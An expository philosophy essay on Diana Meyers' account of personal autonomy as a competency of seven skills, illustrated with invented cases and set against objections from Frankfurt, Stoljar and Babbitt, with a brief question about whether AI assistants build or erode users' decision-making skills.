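# Autonomy as a set of skills, and whether AI assistants build or erode them

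## The problem of doing what one really wants

A person has personal autonomy when she governs her own life by finding out what she really wants and acting on it. In everyday speech, an autonomous person lives by her own standards instead of just doing what others do. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires. In *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), the American philosopher Diana Tietjens Meyers argues that it requires a set of skills, which she calls autonomy competency. On her view, people learn these skills with help from others, have them to different degrees, and can lose them.

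### Personal, moral and political autonomy

The word "autonomy" began in politics. The ancient Greeks applied it to city-states that ruled themselves and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, almost never to persons. It still has that sense when a region demands autonomy from a central government. Political philosophers also apply it to individuals, to mean a right to make certain choices without interference from the state or one's neighbors. The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended such a right in *On Liberty*, arguing that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others.

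Moral autonomy is different. Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher who did most to bring the word "autonomy" into ethics, used it to mean the will's capacity to give itself the moral law. On Kant's account, a merchant who tells the truth to protect his reputation is directed by something outside his will. He acts autonomously when he tells the truth because he could not will lying as a law for everyone.

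Most of the decisions people make in their lives, such as which career to take up, whether to marry and what to do on weekends, are matters of personal autonomy. The boundary between personal and moral decisions is loose. Meyers points out that we condemn some actions as foolish and others as wrong, and she counts a decision as personal if people do not hold one another morally responsible for it. A woman may fulfil all her duties and have all her legal rights but still lack personal autonomy because she is following a plan that someone else made for her.

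Personal autonomy also differs from freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom concerns whether a person can act on her desires, without obstacles and perhaps with enough money and power to succeed, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are her own. An addicted smoker with cash and a shop next door is free to smoke, but she may not be governing herself when she does, even if she runs the rest of her life very well.

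### The puzzle of socialization

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares a person to a state to show why a person's loss of self-government is harder to explain. If the army dictates which laws the president signs, it is fairly easy to say that the army has usurped the president's power. A single person contains no separate party that could do this, so a theory has to explain how one of her own desires could count as an outside force. Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten self-government, but they disagree about why.

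Upbringing raises the same difficulty for everybody. Parents, schools and neighbors give a child her language, her tastes and her sense of what is worth wanting long before she can assess any of it, so it is unclear in what sense her desires are her own. Meyers asks whether a whole life might be no more than "an outcropping of acculturation." Copp, in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, finds it ironic that without the influence of a society we might have no values at all, yet with it we may doubt that a person who lives by her values governs herself. He answers that socialization creates an agent capable of autonomy, so it does not matter that the child never chose her values. This defends socialization in general but does not distinguish a good upbringing from a bad one, and Meyers began with bad upbringings.

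Meyers recalls in her preface, quoted in Charles (2006), *The Limits of ‘Autonomy’ for Feminist Theory*, that her book grew out of a seminar on liberal feminism. The class ran into a paradox about the desires women profess when those desires result from an inferior social position. Suppose a town's schools stopped teaching girls at twelve, and the town's women now say they don't want further education. If an official takes them at their word and offers none, he goes along with the injustice that produced their wish. But if he discounts what they say because of where it came from, he treats grown women as though they could not speak for themselves, which is also unjust. Meyers could not resolve the paradox and concluded that she needed to understand "why some human desires are to be taken more seriously than others."

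The question remains open. Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, list it among those that feminist philosophers ponder. *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* (2024) describes a worry that answering it with a theory that rules out some of women's desires because of their content can end up justifying coercion or disrespect.

### The search for an untouched self

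If socialization accounts for most of what a woman wants, it is natural to suppose that some part of her escaped it, and that what she really wants is whatever that part wants. Meyers calls such theories "ontological" because they make autonomy depend on the existence of a free agent that socialization has not touched. On these theories, autonomy is a form of free will, and the methods for achieving it are, in her phrase, "designed to cleanse the individual of the stain of socialization."

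One of the theories she discusses is the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's. He observed that people want things and also want to have, or not to have, certain desires. A drug addict has a first-order desire for the drug and may have a second-order desire not to be moved by that craving. If it moves her anyway, she fails to govern herself. If she is content for it to move her, then on Frankfurt's account she is autonomous, even though she could not have resisted. A desire becomes her own when she identifies with it wholeheartedly. The approach has been very influential, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* also defines autonomy in terms of desires and reflection on those desires.

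An oppressed or manipulated person may form the second-order judgments that endorse her desires under the same pressures that formed the desires themselves. If those judgments need endorsement from a third layer, the third will need a fourth. Thomas Hill's fictional Deferential Wife is an example of someone whose endorsement is suspect. She moves to a new city for her husband's job, counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison, and tends not to form interests of her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* summarizes Andrea Westlund's point that such a woman seems to identify wholeheartedly with deferring, so Frankfurt's test may well count her as autonomous.

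Gerald Dworkin, whose theory resembles Frankfurt's, tried to avoid such results by adding the condition that the influences on a person must not make her identification with a desire alien to her. He then has to explain which influences subvert people's powers of reflection and which improve them, and that is most of the original puzzle.

Frankfurt did not need to claim that anybody's higher-order desires escape her upbringing, because on accounts like his it makes no difference where they came from. Meyers' criticism applies to him only indirectly, if at all. For endorsement to make a desire one's own, the endorsement must have a stronger claim to be one's own than the desire had. A theorist who bases that claim on the endorsement being exempt from socialization has assumed an untouched agent after all. Without that exemption, the theorist still has to explain why the endorsement has a stronger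 claim.

Meyers's first argument against the idea of an agent untouched by society is that nobody can find one. In *Personale Autonomie ohne Transzendenz* (2013), a revised German version of part of her book, she takes the lessons of Freud and Marx to rule out such an agent and doubts that people could ever free themselves of social influence. This is a claim about human psychology, and in that text she relies on Freud and Marx and refers readers to the book for the detailed critique. Copp gives some independent support by remarking that if everything society put into a person were taken away, there may be no values left for a core self to have.

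Her other objection would apply even if somebody did find such a core. A person who merely discovers her true self cannot redefine it, so someone with unfortunate dispositions could never escape heteronomy, which means living under a rule that is not one's own. This seems backwards, since part of the appeal of governing one's life is having a say in what one becomes. Charles doubts that the objection applies to Frankfurt, and she is probably right, because on his account a person makes a desire her own by identifying with it, which is already a way of defining herself. The objection does hold against anyone who thinks of the true self as a fixed core.

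Meyers grants that social influences can threaten autonomy, and that a person with no control over her own socialization cannot be autonomous. But she denies that becoming autonomous means getting free of those influences. She proposes looking instead at how people arrive at their decisions, and illustrates this with two invented lives.

Martin's parents groomed him to become a doctor like his father and taught him to feel deeply guilty whenever he disappoints them. At college he excels in the sciences and takes the easiest courses he can find in other subjects. Medical training often strikes him as a series of pointless ordeals, but it never occurs to him to ask what the feeling means, let alone to reconsider his choice. At forty he is a respected and wealthy surgeon. Sharon is the only daughter of a widowed tennis coach who hopes to pass on his love of sport but is wary of pushing her.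 She plays well enough to win an athletic scholarship, samples courses in many fields, and gradually comes to find the rivalry within the team oppressive. She weighs the money in a tennis career against her other interests, asks the financial aid office how else she might pay for her studies, and quits the team to become a physical therapist specializing in sports medicine. When her coaches try to lure her back, she turns them down without hesitation.

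Sharon and Martin both had parents who wanted something for them, and Sharon ends up in her father's world after all. Meyers still counts Sharon as autonomous and Martin, in his career, as not. The difference lies in how they chose. Sharon notices that she is unhappy, finds out what else she could do and acts on what she concludes, while Martin does none of this. Meyers allows that Martin may be doing what he wants, but nothing in his story suggests that he is doing what he *really* wants. In her theory, the authentic self takes shape as a person goes about things the way Sharon does.

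Meyers made the contrast easier to draw by giving Martin misgivings that he ignores. A Martin who loved medical school and never considered anything else would be harder to judge. A woman who has thought hard about her submissive role and embraces it is also harder to judge, and Khader (2020) notes that feminist philosophers have different intuitions about her case.

### Relationships, respect and paternalism

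Martin's parents did a good deal to make him the way he is, and Sharon's father did a good deal for her. The role Meyers gives parents places her among the defenders of relational autonomy, a group of views on which social relationships help to produce autonomy or are part of what it is. Feminist philosophers developed these views against the ideal of a self-made man who needs nobody. Some of the views, including Meyers' 1989 theory, are causal and hold that relationships and social conditions foster or stunt the capacity for autonomy. Others include social conditions in the definition of autonomy. For Marina Oshana, slavery is incompatible with autonomy because a slave has no actual power over the course of his life, however well he knows his own mind.

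In the Kantian tradition, people owe one another respect because they can choose their own ends, and they must never treat anyone merely as a means. This capacity to choose does not depend on wealth, talent or anything else particular to a person, so everyone who has it has the same claim to respect. Philosophers accordingly distinguish basic autonomy, the status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself, from ideal autonomy, which few people, if any, achieve. Most adults have basic autonomy. Martin certainly does, and his patients and colleagues would wrong him if they treated him as a child because he never examined his choice of career.

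Treating him that way would be paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding a person's choices for their own good. Parents may decide for a small child because the child cannot yet govern itself. Doing the same to another adult needs a justification, and the standard reason against it is that adult's autonomy. Mill thought we may still argue with someone about how he lives, try to persuade him, or even avoid his company, as long as we don't forbid him to do what harms only himself.

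Most of what helpers do falls between overriding a person and leaving her alone. A friend who helps Martin fill in his medical school application respects his choice. Another friend who asks him why he dreads every term doesn't override that choice either, and she may do more for his autonomy, though he could reasonably object that he only asked for help with the form.

People can now take decisions like this to an assistant, an AI system that converses with a user, gives advice and may act on the user's behalf. An assistant could do much of what Sharon did for herself: draw up the list of careers, weigh the money against her other interests, write to the financial aid office and recommend that she leave the team. Or it could ask her the questions and let her weigh the answers herself. Does an assistant respect its users best by using the skills of self-government for them, or by helping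 them develop those skills?

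## The skills that make up autonomy competency

Meyers treats governing one's own life as a competency, like cooking or carpentry. By a competency, she means a coordinated set of skills with an overall function. Carpenters use their skills to make things out of wood, and cooks use theirs to prepare food that nourishes people and tastes good. A carpenter has to measure, saw and join, and one who saws well but measures badly will build a table that wobbles. Once we know what a competency is for, we can work out which skills belong to it and how well a particular person uses them.

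Autonomy competency is the set of skills people use to govern themselves. According to Meyers, self-governance consists of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction working together. For example, Sharon discovered that the rivalry on her tennis team oppressed her, decided against a life organized around winning, and quit. To do this reliably, a person has to be able to ask herself what she really wants, needs and values, find an answer, act on it, and correct herself if it turns out to be wrong. Because self-correction is part of the competency, an autonomous person can be mistaken about what she wants. She differs from other people in having better skills and the habit of using them, not in having infallible insight into an inner self. Nearly everyone is born with the potential to learn these skills.

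### Seven skills and a job offer

In *The Feminist Debate over Values in Autonomy Theory*, Meyers (2014) lists seven kinds of skill, which she now calls "agentic skills."

Ruth has been a nurse on the same heart ward for eleven years. A larger hospital in a city four hours' drive away has offered her a job managing sixty nurses, at a third more pay, and wants an answer within two weeks. Her father, a widower who lives ten minutes from her, has Parkinson's disease and already needs help with meals and dressing. Her brother lives nearby but visits only on Sundays.

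When Ruth reads the offer her heart sinks, which surprises her, because she has told people for years that she wants to run a ward. Introspection skills make a person sensitive to feelings like this one, and let her interpret them and judge how accurately she understands herself. Ruth's sinking heart could mean that she is afraid of failing, that she feels guilty about her father, or that management doesn't interest her, and each would give her reason to act differently. She notices that the feeling comes when she pictures telling her father and not when she pictures the new office. She also questions her supposed ambition, remembering that she applied for neither of the two management posts that came up on her own ward. Martin noticed his discontent in medical school but never interpreted it. Other people don't notice their feelings at all, or hold on to a flattering picture of themselves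 that their behavior contradicts.

Communication skills let a person draw on other people's observations, knowledge, advice and support. A former colleague who went into management tells Ruth that most of the work is rosters and complaints. The specialist treating her father thinks he will need someone in the house within two years. A friend remarks that Ruth becomes animated when she talks about the students she trains, which Ruth had never noticed. Ruth also asks her father, and learns that he dreads being the reason she stayed. People can fail at communication by never asking, by asking only those who are sure to agree, or by describing the problem so vaguely that they get advice on a different one.

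Since Meyers includes this skill in the competency, taking advice doesn't count against a person's autonomy. Keller's *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics* (1997) developed a "dialogical" model of autonomy from Meyers' account. Keller was defending care ethics, the moral theory that starts from people's relationships of care, against the charge that it had no account of autonomy.

Memory skills let a person recall experiences that bear on the decision, whether her own, ones acquaintances have told her about, or ones from novels and films. Ruth spent six months as acting ward manager. She enjoyed planning the staffing and lost sleep over every disciplinary meeting. She also remembers an aunt who gave up a teaching job to nurse Ruth's grandmother and still spoke of it bitterly twenty years later. Someone with an excellent memory for names and dates can still be poor at this, because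 the skill is recalling what is relevant. If Ruth can think only of her worst week as acting manager, or only of her aunt, she will base her decision on a small, unrepresentative part of what she knows.

So far Ruth has treated the offer as a choice between taking the post and turning it down. Imagination skills enable people to see what other options are feasible. Meyers says people use these skills to preview courses of action and to "audition" conceptions of themselves. Ruth could ask the hospital to hold the post for six months, look for a flat where her father could live with her, or ask her brother to take over three evenings a week. She could also apply to teach nursing students instead. She tries picturing herself as the manager whom junior nurses come to with their problems, and as the daughter who was with her father at the end of his life. Because Meyers restricts the skill to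 feasible options, a person can fail at it by daydreaming about impossible ones as well as by considering only the two most obvious ones.

Ruth then needs analytical and reasoning skills to compare the options. She works out that higher rent and wages for a carer for her father would take up most of the raise. She also sees that hospitals will advertise other management posts, but she won't get these two years with her father back. That doesn't settle the matter, since at her age she can't count on many more offers this good. Without analytical skill, a person may imagine each option vividly and still choose whichever she thought of last.

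A person can reason well without asking what she wants, though people often equate good decisions with good reasoning. Rational choice theory comes close to doing so. In that theory, a person chooses well if she knows the relevant facts and has consistent preferences, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C she also prefers A to C. Ruth could meet this standard with preferences she had taken over wholesale from her mother. Martin reasons perfectly well about which college courses will get him into medical school, but he hasn't asked whether he wants to go there. Meyers' other skills mostly concern that kind of question.

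A week before the deadline, after three night shifts, Ruth snaps at her father for spilling his soup. She goes home convinced that she is a bad daughter and would be a bad manager too. Self-nurturing skills help a person keep or regain her physical and psychological balance after a setback. Ruth needs to sleep and to see that one bad evening doesn't prove either belief, and to put off the decision until she has done both. Otherwise she may stay to atone for her outburst or leave to escape her guilt, just to be rid of the feeling.

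Ruth will need the same skills after she has decided. Meyers says they let a person appreciate the overall worth of what she is doing and trust that she can carry on when she finds that the direction of her life was misguided. If Ruth takes the post and it turns out to be wrong for her, she has to be able to admit it without concluding that her judgment is worthless. People who can't do this sometimes defend a bad choice for years.

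Volitional skills enable a person to resist pressure to conform and to stay committed to her own values and goals. Ruth's relatives assume that a daughter stays with a sick father, though nobody has suggested that her brother should give up anything, and her colleagues assume that a good nurse accepts a promotion. If she decides that she wants the post, she has to hold to that through a difficult family lunch, and if she decides that she doesn't, she has to tell the head nurse who recommended her. Failures of volition can be hard for others to see, because a person who gives in against her own wishes looks much like one who wanted the conventional thing all along. A person can also be too stubborn, clinging to a plan after learning that it was a mistake, and Meyers includes corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction, among the values embedded in the skills.

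### An eighth skill, for changing the options

In *Gender in the Mirror* (2002), Meyers listed an eighth kind, interpersonal skills, which enable people to join forces to change institutions and cultural norms that marginalize their priorities or close off the lives they want. The 2014 list doesn't include these skills.

Ruth's case shows why the omission matters. She might never have had to choose between her father and the post if hospitals let two people share a management job, or if nurses could take a year's leave to look after a parent. Introspection won't get her either change, but she could perhaps get one by finding other nurses with sick parents, agreeing with them on what to ask the hospital for, and keeping the group together. Meyers does say elsewhere that autonomous people try to widen their options to suit themselves, as well as fitting their conduct to the options they have.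 That seems a good reason to keep the eighth skill, though it works too slowly to help Ruth much within two weeks, and a person could be very good at it and still not know what she wanted for herself.

### Using the skills together

The skills depend on one another and aren't used in a fixed order. Ruth's memory of the disciplinary meetings leads her to return to what she felt when she read the offer, and her friend's remark about the students gives her an option she hadn't imagined. When one skill fails, it weakens the others. If Ruth is too exhausted and ashamed to look at her feelings calmly, her reasoning will start from a false account of what she wants. This is why Meyers speaks of a competency and not just a list of abilities, and why a person with six strong skills and one very weak one may govern her life badly.

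Most people don't run through the skills deliberately. Ruth may do much of her thinking while driving to work and would be surprised to hear that she was exercising a competency. Meyers says these skills are second nature to people who have had a fortunate upbringing, who don't need a theory of them, just as nobody needs to understand physiology to walk without bumping into things. Others have to struggle and may need to make decisions methodically. Elsewhere she explicitly denies that autonomy belongs to an articulate, intellectual elite.

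A person can have all these abilities without using them to act autonomously. Meyers imagines a woman who devotes her insight, creativity and tenacity to raising perfect children or writing great novels, and judges her success by other people's standards. If she never considers whether this life expresses her own needs and values, she may be admirable but she isn't acting autonomously. Ruth practices the same abilities at work when she notices a patient's distress, remembers similar cases, and stays calm after a death on the ward. She exercises autonomy only when she also uses them to consider who she is and what matters to her.

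The seven skills also don't determine her answer. If another nurse in Ruth's position used them equally well and took the post while Ruth stayed, both could be autonomous. Philosophers call such a theory value-neutral, meaning that it sets no limits on what a person may autonomously choose. Meyers admits that her description of choosing well relies on values such as rationality, resilience and self-esteem. She compares it to the experimental method, which requires scientists to care about accurate data and replicable results but doesn't determine which questions they ask or what they find.

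### How the authentic self takes shape

On Meyers's account, Ruth's authentic self consists of her autonomy competency together with the abilities, values, interests and goals that result from exercising it. Meyers rejects the idea of a fixed core self, so in her view the skills do not merely uncover real wishes that were already complete inside Ruth.

The skills need something to work on, and a person's upbringing provides most of it. Meyers describes the authentic self as an identity rooted in a person's most lasting feelings and strongest convictions but open to her criticism. Ruth's parents taught her that families look after their own. If she examines that conviction, remembers where it has led people she knows, and finds that she still holds it, it belongs to her authentic self even though she didn't invent it. She may instead find that it was mostly fear of her relatives' disapproval.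 An autonomous person's authentic self includes the traits she likes and those she tacitly accepts, but a trait she dislikes can persist for years without becoming part of it.

Acting on a decision changes the person who made it. Some of her traits grow stronger and others weaker, and she can't foresee exactly which. Meyers' example in the 1989 book is James, who crams so much into his schedule that he reinforces a tendency to be superficial. If he dislikes this about himself, he has to act, perhaps by taking on fewer projects and going into them more deeply. After five years as a manager, Ruth might be less afraid of conflict but also less patient at a bedside. Part of deciding whether she wants the post is deciding whether she wants to change in these ways.

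No single decision can give a person control over this process, because its effects are too hard to predict. Meyers therefore gives an important role to personal ideals, a person's conception of the traits she would like to have and how they fit together. To live in harmony with her authentic self, a person must have plans that suit who she is now, and the self she is becoming must not permanently violate her ideal. Someone with autonomy competency reflects enough to have such standards, is attentive enough to notice gross departures from them, and is inventive enough to find a remedy. So if she leaves herself as she is, we can presume that she is, for now, who she really wants to be, and she can't disclaim responsibility for what she has become.

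A person's choices form the self that she then uses as the standard for later choices. This may seem circular, but she can check her self-understanding by acting on it. If Ruth decides that she is a born manager, takes the post, and is bored by March, her boredom is evidence that she was wrong, and she can revise both the plan and her idea of herself. The circularity would be a serious problem only for someone who couldn't notice the boredom or wouldn't treat it as evidence.

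### Why Meyers asks for an integrated personality

Meyers concedes that calling self-governance the function of autonomy competency isn't very informative, because self-governance is rather mysterious. She looks for a more definite aim that would support self-governance and settles on an integrated personality.

Meyers starts from the fact that people can't deliberate about everything they do. Sharon turns down her old coaches without reconsidering her career, and Meyers wants to explain how such an unreflective act can still be Sharon's own. When a person's traits and goals fit together, her quick responses will usually express what she would have endorsed on reflection. If they clash badly, confusion and ambivalence will often paralyze her, and when she does act on the spur of the moment, she can seldom trust that the act reflects who she is.

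A person can be integrated in this sense and still behave differently in different situations, such as being somber at a funeral in the morning and merry at a wedding in the afternoon. For Meyers, a set of "characterological strands" unifies a personality. These are the marked features we mention when somebody asks what a person is like, and they include temperament, virtues and vices, firmly held principles, and commitments to a career or to other people. In an integrated personality, these strands combine freely with one another, similar ones show up in similar situations, and the person doesn't condemn herself for having them. Julia, one of Meyers' characters, is even-tempered and gets along with people whose opinions she rejects, without giving up her own. Her occasional fury doesn't count against her integration, because she is furious only when she thinks a mild response would be too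 lenient, and she doesn't regret it afterward.

Meyers tests the requirement on people who are sane but not integrated. Stanley, a social worker, throws himself into his job on some days and is careless and self-effacing on others, in much the same circumstances. He knows this and doesn't mind, so he seems to know who he is, accept it and act accordingly. Meyers replies that his acceptance is only tolerance, or even indifference. Suppose that in his zealous moods he hopes to excel, and in his self-effacing moods he hopes to get along with his colleagues. The zeal irritates his colleagues, and the self-effacement holds back his career. If the two goals are incompatible, he is bound to frustrate one, and if they are compatible, he has failed to find a way to achieve both. Either way, he isn't doing what he really wants. Meyers allows that he might sensibly put up with the swings for a while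 if they relieve his anxiety.

She also considers a Stanley who chooses to be capricious because he likes to keep people guessing. This Stanley controls the general character of his life but not what he does from day to day. Any action fits a policy of being unpredictable, so the policy gives him no reason to choose one action over another.

Jennifer is a lawyer whose colleagues know her as merciless and whose children know her as patient and gentle, and she is unaware of the gap. The trouble is that she can't compare her two sets of desires, rather than that she behaves differently at work and at home. Each life becomes indistinct to her while she is in the other, so she can't weigh them against each other or see how what she does in one affects the other. Ruth is at some risk of this too. She gives orders on the ward but agrees with whatever her father says in his kitchen. If she never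 connects the two, her answer to the hospital may depend on where she is when it calls.

Meyers doesn't expect integrated people to be free of conflict. Ruth can want the post and want to be near her father, provided she can give each desire its own sphere or occasion, or satisfy both to an acceptable degree. If she can't, then on Meyers' account she can never adequately express her authentic self, and she isn't fully autonomous, however calmly she bears it. This is a harsh judgment of somebody who has used every skill well and had bad luck, and some feminist critics object to the ideal of a unified life altogether.

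Meyers argues that a person can be autonomous without being happy, though some might think that real autonomy should bring happiness and that integration is too modest an aim. Meyers describes two painters in early twentieth-century Paris whose exhibition the critics ridicule. Henri is delighted, and takes the abuse as proof that his work is revolutionary. Maxine is humiliated, but she can't change her style to please the critics without giving up her integrity as an artist. Both are autonomous, though only Henri is happy. Meyers concludes that autonomous people can be unhappy with their place in the world, but not chronically unhappy with themselves. So Ruth may make the decision she really wants to make and still grieve over her father every evening.

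An autonomous person can be conventional. Some people suspect that anyone who fits in must be a conformist, so a beatnik could show autonomy in Greenwich, Connecticut, but not in Greenwich Village, where beatniks are common. Meyers points out that this would make society the final judge of who is autonomous, because nobody could be autonomous without defying convention. If Ruth stays home to look after her father, the fact that her relatives expect it doesn't show whether the choice was hers.

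### Single decisions and the course of a life

A person has episodic autonomy when she uses her autonomy skills to work out what she really wants to do in a particular situation, such as whether to accept an offer, and acts on the answer. She has programmatic autonomy when she does the same with the question of how she really wants to live. The *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between autonomy as a general condition of a person and autonomy with respect to one trait or motive. For example, a smoker may be autonomous in general but not with respect to her smoking.

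Programmatic autonomy depends on having a life plan, which for Meyers is a rough outline, only partly put into words, of a life worth living for one particular person. The plan includes at least one activity the person consciously wants to pursue, one value she wants to promote or one emotional tie she wants to maintain. She fills in details when she needs them and stays ready to revise the rest. Meyers thinks almost every sane person has such a plan, except perhaps people who constantly lack the necessities of life.

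Good individual decisions don't necessarily add up to a good plan. Suppose Ruth has spent the past eleven years making good decisions one at a time. She took on night shifts because she wanted to pay off her debts. When a friend fell ill, she gladly covered for her. She put off a training course because her father had just had his diagnosis and she preferred to be with him that winter. After each decision she could honestly say that she had done what she wanted. Together, these decisions have made her a night nurse and her father's main carer, with no new qualification, and she never asked herself whether she wanted that life.

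Meyers argues in her 1989 book that a series of episodically autonomous choices does not amount to an implicit life plan that is itself autonomous. People can be content with each piece of their conduct and firmly reject the whole once they see it, so we can't presume that a person's plan is autonomous until she has examined it. The job offer matters partly because it makes Ruth examine hers. If she approved of it, she would have programmatic autonomy from then on.

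The dependence in the other direction is stronger. When a person has chosen her plan autonomously and stays alert to signs that it no longer suits her, many of the things she does without thinking are autonomous because they follow from the plan. This is how Sharon can turn down her coaches in a sentence. Martin's unreflective acts also follow from a plan, but that doesn't show that they are autonomous, because he took the plan over from his parents and ignores every sign of his own discontent. He can still have some episodic autonomy, and Meyers allows that he may make autonomous decisions about particular patients or occasionally take an independent stand in his profession.

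A plan also helps a person when she has to decide quickly. According to Meyers, when the stakes are high, our upbringing and whatever is most threatening about the situation are likely to influence our immediate reactions too much. Ruth has two weeks to decide, and her father is frightened. If she has already thought through how much her career and her family matter to her, she can test her panic against that view. Otherwise, she has only her feelings, intuitions and arguments of the moment.

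Meyers doubts that anybody could do without a plan by consulting herself afresh on every occasion. This would take up time needed for acting, and if none of her decisions ever became a lasting commitment, it isn't clear what self she would be consulting.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy competency comes in degrees, and Meyers' 1989 book describes three. Minimally autonomous people have some disposition to consult themselves and some ability to act on what they find. Fully autonomous people have "a complete repertory of well developed and well coordinated autonomy skills," together with a wide range of other knowledge and abilities. Medially autonomous people fall anywhere between the two. Meyers doesn't draw sharp lines between the degrees, and she thinks only the person herself can ultimately measure her own autonomy.

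Autonomy skills can't do much without other knowledge and abilities. If Ruth knew nothing about budgets, Parkinson's disease or the price of flats, she could be very good at introspection and still have little control over what happened to her. Learning about these things would increase her autonomy without improving any of her autonomy skills.

Full autonomy also requires programmatic autonomy, so a person who has only ever decided one thing at a time isn't fully autonomous. She may still have what Meyers calls pockets of autonomy, in particular actions, and threads of autonomy, in one part of her life. Meyers' example of a thread is a clinically insane artist who controls very little of his daily life but is autonomous in his art. On this scale Ruth, before the offer came, was medially autonomous because she decided things well but had never considered her life as a whole. As a responsible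 adult, she has the same right to make her own decisions as a fully autonomous person.

People can have the same degree of autonomy competency with different strengths. Meyers read the social psychology of the 1980s as showing that girls' upbringing left women better in touch with their inner lives but less confident and more open to influence, so they often failed to act on what they knew about themselves. Men, on her reading, found it harder to discuss their feelings and to consult themselves. She judged the damage to women to be worse overall, and placed most women in the lower part of the medial range and most men well inside it. The studies are more than thirty-five years old, and because they compare groups, they don't show where any particular man or woman stands. Of the seven skills, the women she described were weakest in volition and self-nurturing, and the men in introspection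 and communication, so they would need different help.

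## Objections to treating autonomy as a set of skills

Some critics think Meyers' theory requires too little for autonomy, because someone who uses every skill well may still follow oppressive norms or live under another person's power. Others think it requires too much, because people can govern their lives without a life plan or an integrated personality.

### Skilful choices that follow oppressive norms

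The sociologist Kristin Luker interviewed women who could get contraception and knew how to use it, but had unwanted pregnancies and then abortions. Some of them thought it unseemly for a woman to plan for sex. Others believed that pregnancy raised a woman's worth, or that it was normal for a woman to prove her fertility to a man or his family before marriage. Luker argued that the women had rationally weighed the drawbacks and benefits of contraception and decided to take a risk.

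The philosopher Natalie Stoljar used these interviews to argue against procedural theories of autonomy, such as Meyers', which judge a desire by how a person formed or examined it, not by what the desire is for. According to Lee's *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* (2022), Stoljar concluded that Luker's women would pass all the tests such theories propose, including whether a woman endorses her desires, whether they cohere, and whether she knows herself. Yet Stoljar thinks they weren't autonomous, because of what she calls "the feminist intuition", which holds that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous.

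Stoljar argues that if procedural accounts of autonomy can't explain the intuition that choices shaped by oppressive norms aren't autonomous, the content of those norms must explain it. She therefore holds that autonomy requires "normative competence," which combines the ability to reflect critically on one's decisions with true beliefs. On her view, a woman who has internalized the norm that motherhood makes her worth more holds a false belief and can't see that it is false.

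Meyers asks for more than endorsement and coherence, so some of Luker's women would probably fall short of her standard too. A woman who can't admit to herself that she is planning to have sex isn't introspecting well, and one who sees no way to keep a man except by getting pregnant may lack imagination. But a woman might use all seven skills as well as Ruth did and still conclude that a wife should obey her husband. Stoljar would say she isn't autonomous in this, while Meyers would have to say she may be.

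Luker's interviews may not be the best evidence for Stoljar's side. Elizabeth Sperry, as Lee reports, points out that a woman could know that men would consider her a "real woman" only if she proved her fertility, without believing it herself. Women in the 1960s had strong economic reasons to marry, so she may have been bargaining with men's values rather than acting on false values of her own. One woman told Luker that she stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, which Sperry reads as a protest. Sperry accepts that some of the other women had internalized the norms, and the hypothetical obedient wife certainly has, so the problem remains.

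### Using values without prescribing choices

Meyers agrees with Stoljar that a feminist theory should help explain how women resist oppression. But she doubts that anyone can infer that a woman lacks autonomy because she complies with a subordinating norm. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper's collection, she argues that philosophers have confused two ways a theory of autonomy can involve values.

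Meyers places theories of autonomy on a "Directivity Axis" according to how much they prescribe what autonomous people do. Value-neutral theories are at zero. At the other end are value-saturated theories such as Susan Babbitt's, on which a woman cannot autonomously defer to her husband, and a member of a marginalized group with a talent for medical research cannot autonomously choose to be a pharmacist instead. Value-laden theories lie in between. They might allow a person to comply autonomously with minor oppressive norms but not with the most harmful ones, or to comply for reasons of her own but not simply to fit a feminine mold. Stoljar's theory may belong here, since she sometimes objects only to women being "overly influenced" by such norms.

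The other way is by drawing on values to describe how autonomous people choose. Theories on this "Constitutivity Axis" differ in which values they include, not by degree. Even rational choice theory, which looks as neutral as a theory can, relies on the values of consistency and knowledge of the facts. Meyers places the values embedded in the autonomy skills she describes, such as perspicacity, resilience and tenacity, on this axis. They don't determine what a person chooses, just as the values behind the experimental method don't determine an experiment's result. Resilience helps Ruth recover from a bad evening with her father, but it doesn't determine whether she should take the job. She can be autonomous without being committed to these values, as long as she displays them in how she makes choices.

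Meyers developed the distinction partly in reply to the philosopher Paul Benson, who had classed her theory as "weakly substantive," between neutral and prescriptive theories. On a single axis, any theory that mentioned a value would count as partly prescriptive, and neutrality would be impossible by definition. Benson has since told Meyers that he accepts the two axes.

The axes are not wholly independent, however. Meyers acknowledges that Stoljar's set of values includes true beliefs about correct norms, so anyone who follows an incorrect norm has already failed to choose autonomously. Whether Meyers' own theory is neutral therefore depends on what her set includes. Perspicacity and tenacity seem compatible with neutrality, but self-esteem is harder to reconcile with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meyers holds that a person who has lost self-respect through oppression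 may not achieve autonomy competency. On Meyers' theory, the Deferential Wife can autonomously move to a new city for her husband's job, since another woman could make the same move for her own reasons. But she can hardly move autonomously while counting her own wishes as negligible. The theory thus allows almost every choice but excludes a life of thinking little of oneself. This exclusion seems reasonable, though it makes the theory slightly less neutral than Meyers claims.

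Meyers does not go further and exclude oppressive choices altogether, partly because feminists disagree about which practices are oppressive. Their views have changed greatly, so a theory based on today's list may rule out choices that later feminists defend. A prescriptive theory also puts much of the work of fighting injustice on the women who suffer it, since each must find her own way around hostile institutions or no longer count as autonomous. Meyers thinks social movements and people with power should do that work.

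She also objects to Babbitt's view that a person may gain autonomy through a conversion they didn't autonomously choose. An involuntary transformation can just as easily turn someone into the mindless follower of a cult leader. Babbitt agrees that this can happen, but then she needs to explain how to recognize who can be trusted to do the converting.

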